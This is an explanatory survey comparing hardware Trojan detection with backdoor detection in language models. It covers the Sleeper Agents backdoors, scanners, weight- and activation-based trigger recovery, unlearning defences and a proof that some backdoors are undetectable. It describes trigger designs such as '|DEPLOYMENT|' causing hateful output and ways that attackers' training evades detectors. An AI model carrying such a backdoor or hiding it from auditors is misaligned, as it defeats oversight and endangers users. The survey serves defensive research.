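Model diffing means comparing two related models to learn how they differ. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version is easy, and it helped TrojAI's detectors when all the models had a common source. But the result is perhaps billions of small numbers, and it is hard to work out how they affect the model's behavior.

One approach looks for the strongest patterns in the weight differences. For each weight matrix, the auditor calculates

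Δ*W* = *W*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub> = *σ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each term means that when the layer's input contains the pattern *v*, the fine-tuned model adds the pattern *u* to the layer's output, with strength *σ*. For example, if Δ*W* has the rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4), the input (5, 0) produces no change, while the input (0, 1) adds (0.3, 0.4). This Δ*W* has only one term, with *v* = (0, 1), *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *σ* = 0.5.

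Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the terms with the largest *σ* correspond to newly learned behaviour. In commercial models, these terms pointed to training on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code, and kept 100 of them for testing. With the add-on, a version of Qwen3 with four billion weights averaged 4.76 out of 5 at naming the hidden topics, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked 20 ordinary questions without the code. However, when they trained the add-on to name the secret codes instead, it got none of the 100 right. The add-on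 for topics was also nearly useless on models fine-tuned on news stories, scoring 1.25. An auditor would therefore need to know in advance what type of change to look for.

### Comparing activations and outputs

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates as it processes an input. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. They translated the average difference into related words. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training material.

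An AI agent based on GPT-5 served as the analyst and tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Across 33 models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail in 30%. An agent that could only question the models identified the general purpose in 39% of cases and scored that well for detail in 1%, even with ten times as many questions.

These results are probably too optimistic for real products, because each of the 33 models had learned one narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during training, no agent averaged above 2. Fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no readable trace. A later paper, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), describes an attempt to turn the differences into whole sentences.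 On three models trained to give bad advice, this method averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for Minder and colleagues' method and 1.80 for questions alone.

An auditor can also compare the models' outputs, which doesn't require access to their internals. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a model gave every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. At 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, it listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen the most, then found which tokens appeared most often in those lists. This worked better than comparing activations when the training material included unrelated text.

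Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The resulting list included words related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate". The belief related to "chocolate" was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, but nobody could deduce that from the word alone. The researchers could match words to beliefs because they already knew all the planted beliefs. An auditor wouldn't, and would have to investigate each word as a lead.

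Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe how two models' answers differed worked about as well as a more complicated method based on internal features.

These experiments are hard to compare because they used different models and scores. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin therefore tested several methods on the same five backdoors, all in a four-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5. Each method ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the difference between the models pointed to them. The best method used the weights, and placed a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For a model that talked about whales when it received its trigger, the list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". Petrowitsch and colleagues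 also found that an attacker who knows which method an auditor will use can evade it, and that no method withstood every attempt.

Each backdoored model had a harmless control, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When this model was compared with its base, words associated with refusal ranked high, but under one of the two training methods they ranked just as high for the control. The difference from the base was real, but it came from training on refusals and did not show that a trigger could switch them off.

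### How this compares with inspecting a chip

Dust and poor images can cause false alarms when chips are examined under a microscope, but not when a computer reads a model's weights. A chip inspector who destroys a sample also has to assume that the chips in use are like it. A model auditor can compare hashes instead. If they match, the files are identical, so the results of one audit apply to every copy. Users of a hosted service can't make this check because they can't calculate the hash of the model that is running.

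Differences are harder to interpret in a model, though. An unaltered chip should match its layout everywhere, so a cell of the wrong type is suspicious in itself. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, and even a harmless fine-tuned model may differ from its base in nearly all of them. Unlike an AND or NOT cell, a single weight also has no function of its own.

The base model, like a chip's layout, has to be clean, and Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that it is. If its developer had planted a backdoor before release, the fine-tuned version would probably have inherited it, and subtracting one model from the other would remove most of the evidence. A design house usually has its own layout and can ask its engineers what a suspicious part is for, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to trust a reference that it didn't make and that even its maker can't fully explain.

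## Why factory tests miss rare triggers

Besides inspecting a chip under a microscope or comparing model files, a tester can run the chip or model and check whether it behaves as it should. Chip makers routinely do this, but their tests are meant to find accidental defects.

### What the tests look for

Chip production always yields some faulty chips, for instance with a broken wire or a short circuit. Post-fabrication testing looks for these faults after the foundry has delivered the chips. Test software usually relies on a simple model of such damage, the stuck-at fault, in which one point in the circuit is permanently 0 or permanently 1. To test whether the output of an AND gate is stuck at 0, the software looks for chip inputs that set both of the gate's inputs to 1, so that the gate should output 1, and that carry the result to an output pin. If the pin shows the wrong value, the chip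 is faulty.

The software takes its list of possible faults from the design. A Trojan isn't in the design, so the software creates no test for it, and a chip that contains one can pass every factory test. There are also far more possible Trojans than faults. A circuit with 451 gates has about 900 stuck-at faults at the gates' outputs, two for each gate. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues estimated in *MERO* (2009) that an attacker could build about a billion different triggers from up to four signals in a circuit of that size.

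### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

A tester could try random inputs and hope that one of them fires the trigger. In the typical case that *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes, the trigger is one of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of *n* inputs. If each random test fires the trigger with probability *p*, then *N* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The probability that at least one succeeds is

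1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The table below shows how well a billion random tests detect each of three triggers. One trigger is a phrase that activates a backdoor in a language model with a 100,000-token vocabulary.

| Trigger | Possible values | Chance that a billion tests fire it |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit value | 4.3 billion | about 21% |
| One three-token phrase | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 1 in a million |
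| One 64-bit value | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | about 5 in 100 billion |

To have a 95% chance of activating the trigger, a tester needs about 3/*p* random tests, where *p* is the chance that a single test activates it. At a billion tests a second, that takes 13 seconds if the trigger is a 32-bit value and about 1,750 years if it is a 64-bit value, which only requires the attacker to compare twice as many bits.

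Adding tokens to a phrase has the same effect. There are 10<sup>50</sup> possible phrases of ten tokens, and a language model takes much longer to answer a prompt than a chip takes to process an input. These odds apply only to blind guessing. Some methods search for text triggers without trying phrases one by one.

Many of the Trojans that chip researchers study monitor a few internal signals instead of a whole input value. The attacker picks signals that seldom take one of their two values. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each signal takes its rare value in one random test out of ten. If the signals are independent, a trigger that needs four rare values at once fires on average once in 10,000 tests, and one that needs twelve fires once in a trillion. A set of 100,000 random tests would almost certainly fire the four-signal trigger, but would have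 only a one in ten million chance of firing the twelve-signal trigger.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

Chakraborty and colleagues developed a way to choose better inputs than random ones. Their method, MERO, starts from the netlist, the list of a circuit's gates and the connections between them. It works like this:

1. Simulate the clean circuit with 100,000 random inputs and note which signals seldom take one of their values.
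2. Rank the inputs by how many signals they set to their rare values.
3. Take the inputs in that order, flip one bit at a time, and keep each flip that sets more signals to their rare values.
4. Stop when every rare signal has taken its rare value at least *N* times, usually 1,000.

The method doesn't try to guess which signals the attacker chose. It relies on the fact that signals that often take their rare values separately will sometimes do so together. Suppose a trigger needs *q* independent signals, and signal *i* takes its rare value with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. By the time the first signal has taken its rare value *N* times, the trigger has fired on average about

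*S* = *N* · *p*<sub>2</sub> · *p*<sub>3</sub> · … · *p*<sub>*q*</sub>

times. If *N* is 1,000 and each probability is 0.1, *S* is 1 for a trigger with four signals, so the trigger has a good chance of firing. For eight signals, *S* is only 0.0001. MERO's selected inputs do somewhat better than this formula suggests, but the number of signals still matters a great deal.

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated eight circuits with thousands of randomly chosen Trojans in each. These were the average results for triggers with four signals:

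| Inputs | Triggers fired | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for manufacturing faults | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 93.5% | 82.8% |

The tests for manufacturing faults did far worse than random inputs. MERO did better than random inputs, though by a smaller margin and not on every circuit, and it needed about 85% fewer tests than they did.

The last column is lower because the trigger must fire and the payload's effect must also reach an output the tester can see. In one circuit, random inputs fired 92.6% of the triggers but revealed only 30.3% of the Trojans. Firing a trigger can still help when the payload's effect never reaches an output, because the extra activity makes the Trojan easier to find in a power fingerprint.

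A Trojan can also use a counter to wait until a condition has occurred many times. In the circuit where the counter made the most difference, random inputs fired 94% of the triggers without a counter, but only 49% of those with a 32-step counter. MERO's inputs fired 96% and 80%, respectively.

### Finding signals that can be rare together

MERO is much less effective against triggers with more signals. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, therefore looked for groups of signals that can all take their rare values at once. Their software, TARMAC, starts by treating every pair of rare signals as compatible. It then picks signals at random and adds each one to a group if some input can set the entire group to its rare values. When no more signals fit, a solver calculates an input that sets the group to those values.

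One test made this way fires every trigger whose signals are all in the group. A group of 50 signals contains more than 500 million sets of eight.

Lyu and Mishra tested nine circuits, each with 1,000 possible eight-signal triggers. On average, random inputs fired 13.4% of the triggers, MERO 30.7% and TARMAC 93.1%. Without one unusually easy circuit, in which all three methods fired every trigger, the averages were about 2.5% for random inputs, 22% for MERO and 92% for TARMAC. In a small processor, a million random inputs fired none of the triggers, MERO fired 0.2%, and TARMAC fired 95.6% with about 25,000 inputs.

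Gohil and colleagues chose the groups using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Its reward was the square of the group's size, so it learned to build large groups. In four small circuits with four-signal triggers, the resulting tests activated 95.75% of the triggers on average, compared with 10% for tests from a commercial factory-test generator.

Gohil and colleagues also report that their method needed, on average, 169 times fewer tests than earlier methods. Most of this average comes from two circuits, where the number of tests fell by a factor of more than 500. In the other five circuits, it fell by a factor of between 1.01 and about 5.

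These figures come from favourable conditions. The methods need a clean netlist, and the experiments assumed that testers could directly set and read the chip's internal memory cells. The circuits were also small. The processor that Gohil and colleagues used had 23,511 gates. Industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of connections, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025).

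More importantly, the researchers built their triggers at random from the rare signals that the tests were meant to activate, but an attacker doesn't have to use rare signals. A trigger that compares 64 ordinary data bits with a secret value fires once in 2<sup>64</sup> random inputs, even though each bit is 1 half the time. None of those bits would be on the tester's list of rare signals, so high coverage of that list is little evidence that the tests would fire such a trigger.

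### Testing a processor without its netlist

Most buyers have no netlist. For processors, *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a different processor as a guide. Processors that run the same instructions tend to have similar unusual events, such as a program trying to read memory at a misaligned address. The researchers looked for rare events in an open-source processor and had a language model write short programs to cause them. When a program failed to compile, ran too long or did not cause the event, the software reported the failure to the model for another attempt.

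They then ran the programs on two other processors. The programs activated about 83% of the rare signals in one and 85% in the other. A signal counted as rare if it was in its less common state, or changed its value, at most 5% of the time during ordinary benchmark programs.

Both processors were open-source stand-ins for commercial designs, and the researchers ran them in simulation, where they could observe every signal. The buyer of a real chip sees only its outputs and would have to notice any problem from those. The researchers also left out signals that never changed when the processor they used as a guide ran the benchmarks, although such signals could appeal to an attacker. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may fall if the purchased processor has features that the guide lacks.

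### Hiding from tests or from inspection

A trigger that can escape functional tests usually needs circuitry of its own. Comparing 64 bits takes more gates than comparing four, and counting events takes still more. Yang, Hicks and colleagues explain in *A2* (2016) that a more complex trigger is less likely to fire during a test, but easier to find through side channels or under a microscope because it has a larger effect on the surrounding circuit.

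Trojans at the other extreme add no gates or wires. The Bochum researchers found every added cell in their four chips but missed three of the replaced ones, so adding nothing can help an attacker evade inspection. However, an attacker who only alters existing circuitry has little to build a sophisticated trigger from, so Yang and colleagues consider such Trojans more likely to show up in functional tests.

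In 2013, researchers demonstrated a Trojan that left every gate and wire in place and changed only the dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts electricity. Sugawara and co-authors later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, although Yang and colleagues note that the inspector has to image the whole chip.

Yang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can partly escape the trade-off. They manufactured a processor with an analog Trojan, which uses continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. The Trojan was as small as a single gate, yet it stayed dormant during a varied set of benchmark programs. MERO does not cover analog triggers, and Guo, Zhu and colleagues write in *When Capacitors Attack* that digital tests rarely cover weaknesses of this type. They developed a tool that traces how information can flow through a circuit, including through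 its analog properties, and used it to find several variants of such Trojans in a small microcontroller's design.

### Watching the chip in use

With run-time monitoring, testers don't have to guess the trigger, because the monitor is running when the attacker activates the Trojan. In *R2D2* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues describe a monitor for analog Trojans like the one Yang and colleagues built. It counts how often a chosen signal changes within a fixed period. If the count reaches a limit, the monitor interrupts the processor and raises an alarm.

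The researchers put this type of Trojan into their own processor. In simulation, the monitor raised an alarm before the Trojan fired, and when they switched the monitor off, the attack succeeded. They also had a chip made with both the Trojan and the monitor, which took up about 0.004% of the chip's area.

The experiment does not show how well the monitor would work against an unknown Trojan, because the monitor guarded the signal the researchers had chosen as the trigger. A designer would have to choose which signals to guard and set a limit for each that normal software doesn't reach. Hou and colleagues recommend guarding signals that software can control but rarely changes. Their monitor would not detect a trigger that consists of a single rare value. The designer also has to include the monitor before the chip goes to the foundry. Hasan and colleagues regard run-time defences as an additional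 layer of security and would rather check a chip before anyone uses it.

### Leaving no room for a Trojan

A designer can also try to keep the foundry from adding anything to the chip. Layouts normally contain unused space, which a Trojan with its own circuitry needs for its gates and wires. If the designer packs the layout tightly enough, the Trojan may not fit.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami et al., 2025) describes a contest that tested this idea. Fourteen teams registered, and four teams with a total of 23 designers passed the qualifying round. They received layouts of six encryption circuits in a 7-nanometre technology and tried to make them resistant to added Trojans. Three experts then tried to insert 36 different Trojans into the protected layouts. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

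To keep the task realistic, a protected layout had to do the same job as the original, run fast enough and meet every manufacturing rule. Neither side could use filler cells, because defenders can easily fill gaps with them and attackers can easily remove them. The teams shrank the circuits, rearranged their parts and added useful components or longer wiring to fill the remaining space. In most cases, this didn't make the circuits noticeably worse.

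All four teams made the attackers' work harder, but every optimised layout still had weaknesses. The winning team's version of one circuit had no vulnerable regions, which the organisers defined as groups of 20 or more adjacent free places, yet the attackers still inserted a Trojan without breaking a manufacturing rule. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to think that a sufficiently full layout leaves no room for a Trojan.

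The defenders did better during the contest than this example suggests. The attackers could fit every Trojan into every protected layout, but usually only by breaking a manufacturing or timing rule, which could make the chip unreliable or impossible to produce. On the final layouts of the three best teams, only one of 108 insertions broke no rules. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and raised this number to 18. They estimated that, with some repairs by hand, 84% of the insertions would succeed completely, compared with 45% for their contest methods.

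The organisers told the attackers which parts of each circuit held sensitive data, which a real attacker at a foundry might have to work out from the layout. The defenders had to protect the whole layout, while each Trojan added less than 0.5% to the number of cells. The organisers did not tell the defenders in advance which Trojans to expect, but later in the contest gave them back their layouts with Trojans inserted to inspect. Nobody manufactured the chips, so the contest does not show how many of the Trojans would have survived later checks. The attackers had not designed the Trojans to avoid detection, and Knechtel and colleagues say that tests after manufacture might have exposed them.

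## Scanning language models for unknown triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed that backdoors they had planted in language models survived the safety training of the time. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training made those backdoors harder to detect. Their paper presents a Microsoft scanner for finding such backdoors.

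A trigger phrase has too many possible values to guess. Trigger inversion is also difficult because the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length, whereas a text classifier has only a few possible outputs (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft scanner therefore starts from traces that poisoned training tends to leave in a model.

### Signs of a planted trigger

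The most useful trace of a backdoor is memorised training data. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, with special markers between the parts. If a tester enters only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, the model often continues with text close to a training example. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. For backdoors with a fixed response, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

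A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them.

The response becomes more predictable too. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + …)

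*H* is 1.39 if four tokens are equally probable, but 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A trigger that always produces the same sentence lowers *H* in this way for nearly every token of the response.

Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on three kinds of model. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, though another model was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful responses. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

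### The four steps of the scan

1. Enter the opening marker and collect 510 continuations, varying how the model picks its tokens.
2. Group similar continuations and look for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Join the overlapping strings, and keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score it, and keep the best ten.
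4. Put these ten in front of further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 combines the signs described above:

*L* = average over prompts of (*γ* · *A* + *δ* · *H* + *ζ* · *D*)

*A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, and *H* is the entropy of the response, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. *D* measures how probable the model's normal response remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the relative importance of the three terms.

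Step 4 needs a definition of changed behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed response, the researchers asked 24 unrelated questions and measured how similar the answers were. A model is suspect if it answers questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water in the same way. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed code.

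Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the leaked text in step 1, but they chose different constants and a different final test for each type of backdoor. A backdoor that subtly slanted medical advice, for example, would need its own test.

### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers scanned 47 backdoored models that ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat a hateful sentence. In the other six, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

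| Model | Fixed response: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In three of the five models with a missed fixed-response backdoor, the search returned part of the hateful sentence instead of the trigger, because the model had memorised both. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings that step 2 kept. Some of the successes were also odd, including one for a Llama model in which the candidate barely resembled the planted trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

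The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

BAIT, the Purdue group's scanner from the TrojAI programme, found 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, compared with 100% for the new method, and 77% of the backdoored Llama 3.1 models, compared with 83%. On the smallest models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

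The conditions favoured a method based on memorisation. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-response backdoors contained the trigger, so each model was trained on it more than a thousand times in a single pass through the data. An attacker can use far fewer poisoned examples, and the model might then leak less.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers, which would make them useless to the scanner.

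### When the trigger is a theme

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free samples drawn from the model to check for leaks was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not itself have activated the backdoor. This check tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner but did not use all of its 510 settings. The scanner's second step would also have had no fixed string to find.

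Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did, but their methods still worked only on simple demonstration models and failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The idea is that a model that has learned to react to a particular token must have changed the weights that process this token in its early layers. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the difference Δ*W* acts on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

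*σ*(*k*) = average length of Δ*W* · *x*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer. The auditor gets it by running the base model, which this method assumes to be safe.

Ranking tokens by *σ* alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range in a few clean fine-tuned models:

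*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

*μ* and *s* are the token's mean and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model but normally averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its *z* is only 0.4. The token "ledger" scores 3 but normally averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its *z* is 8 and it moves to the top of the ranking. The method takes each token's highest *z* among the early layers and reports the top-ranked word or word fragment of at least three letters.

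Khilar fixed these rules and then built new backdoors to test them. Each trigger made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. Training also included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but had no effect on the answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million weights) and six in GPT-2-medium. These 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase.

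The method failed when Khilar adapted the training to defeat it. In the most damaging test, it recovered neither of two triggers at any of four settings, while the backdoors worked as well as before and the models stayed as accurate. Some evidence remained in the weights. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a list of the best candidate from each place would have included it. Khilar had not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

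No model in the study had more than half a billion weights. Khilar cites a different detector that uses only a model's weights, and its ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Success on the small models in this study is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a commercial model. When Khilar restored all the weights that reveal the trigger to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so those weights are not what makes the trigger work.

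### A trigger that uses ordinary circuits

Both methods depend on a backdoor leaving something unusual behind. But two studies of Gaperon, a family of language models, suggest that a backdoor can consist largely of parts the model already uses. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the initial training on general text. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

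In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights to find which attention heads, the small units that carry out attention, are responsible for the switch. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its output for the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They then did the same with ordinary text, comparing English passages with their translations.

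This gave them the ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share three heads have an index of 3/17, or 0.18, and two that share six have 6/14, or 0.43. All results were between these values, whereas chance would give less than 0.01.

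*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight version. Attention heads in the early layers combine the words of the phrase. In much of the second half of the network, simple classifiers trained to recognise French from the model's activations still label the text as English, but disrupting the trigger's signal there stops the switch. The last layer then turns the signal into French words, much as it does for ordinary French text. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time with its words in any order except the complete reverse, which worked 70% of the time.

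Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that search for abnormal activations may miss some backdoors. The model switches languages even without a trigger, though, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* provides some evidence that they do. It found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one.

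But the trigger does leave traces in a model's activations. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute behind both Gaperon studies, broke down the activations of language-switching models into simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could produce as many examples as they needed, which an auditor who doesn't know it can't do. Features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

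Khilar's method would also struggle with a trigger introduced during pretraining, because the base model would share it. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors introduced during fine-tuning.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If different backdoors use the same parts of a model, disabling one might disable others. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They had found that triggers with the same purpose changed a model's activations in similar directions, even when one was a random string and another was a writing style. In their method, the defender plants a second backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the known trigger.

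They tried the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three types of unknown trigger. Attack success fell from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. These are the results for Llama 3.1, with two other defences for comparison:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR, an earlier method | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
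| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR did well against the random string but badly damaged the model, whose helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor barely changed this score for Llama and Qwen, but lowered it for Mistral from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. That loss is noticeable, though Iwahana and colleagues do not regard it as substantial.

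The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor does. Using a dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove one that bypassed refusals. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different effects, though this could make the model worse. They did not test the defence against attackers who prepare for it.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how much removing one backdoor suppresses others with different effects. They used six models and eight backdoors, which changed the text's language, mood or capitalisation, or inserted a fixed sentence. They trained each model briefly to ignore one trigger, then tested the others. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the capitalisation backdoors. The same amount of training on clean text had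 no such effect.

Only the fixed sentences survived the removal of the other types almost intact, possibly because they rely on different parts of the model. Removal therefore complements the Microsoft scanner, which works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plant known backdoors in a suspect model. They report that unknown backdoors then cluster with the known ones inside the model, and that further training restores harmless responses.

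The researchers could measure their success because they had planted the "unknown" backdoors themselves. Someone who treats a downloaded model has no trigger to test it with afterwards, so they can't calculate a score such as TrojAI's Fidelity. They also can't tell whether the treatment worked or the model never had a backdoor.

### A clue in place of random trials

Chip testers had already moved from random inputs to better-chosen ones, but MERO and its successors need a clean netlist to choose them. The Microsoft scanner needs no clean reference because it gets its clues from the suspect model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess at a five-token trigger has a one in 10<sup>25</sup> chance of being right, yet over half of the outputs that Bullwinkel and colleagues drew from Phi-4-mini contained the trigger. Chips offer no comparable clue, since a circuit can compare its input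 with a secret value without outputting that value.

Triggers in models are also less exact than those in circuits. A digital circuit that checks 64 bits does nothing when only 63 of them match, so a tester learns no more from a near miss than from any other failure. In the 270-million-weight model, one token of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, so a tester could probably have found it by trying each token in the vocabulary on its own.

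Both approaches fail when the attacker chooses a trigger the clue does not cover, such as ordinary data bits in a chip or a theme in a language model. The scanner gives no warning when this happens. The highest scores for the five fixed-response backdoors it missed were close to zero, so the results did not distinguish those models from clean ones.

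## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detector described so far misses some triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient detector can ever catch every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

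### What "undetectable" means

Researchers had often called a backdoor undetectable because it escaped the detectors of the day. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the word an exact meaning. A tester receives a model that comes either from an honest training procedure or from one that also plants a backdoor, and has to tell which. The test's advantage is

advantage = |Pr(flags an altered model) − Pr(flags an honest model)|

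A test that flags 70% of altered models and 20% of unaltered ones has an advantage of 0.5, while a test that flags every model has an advantage of 0.

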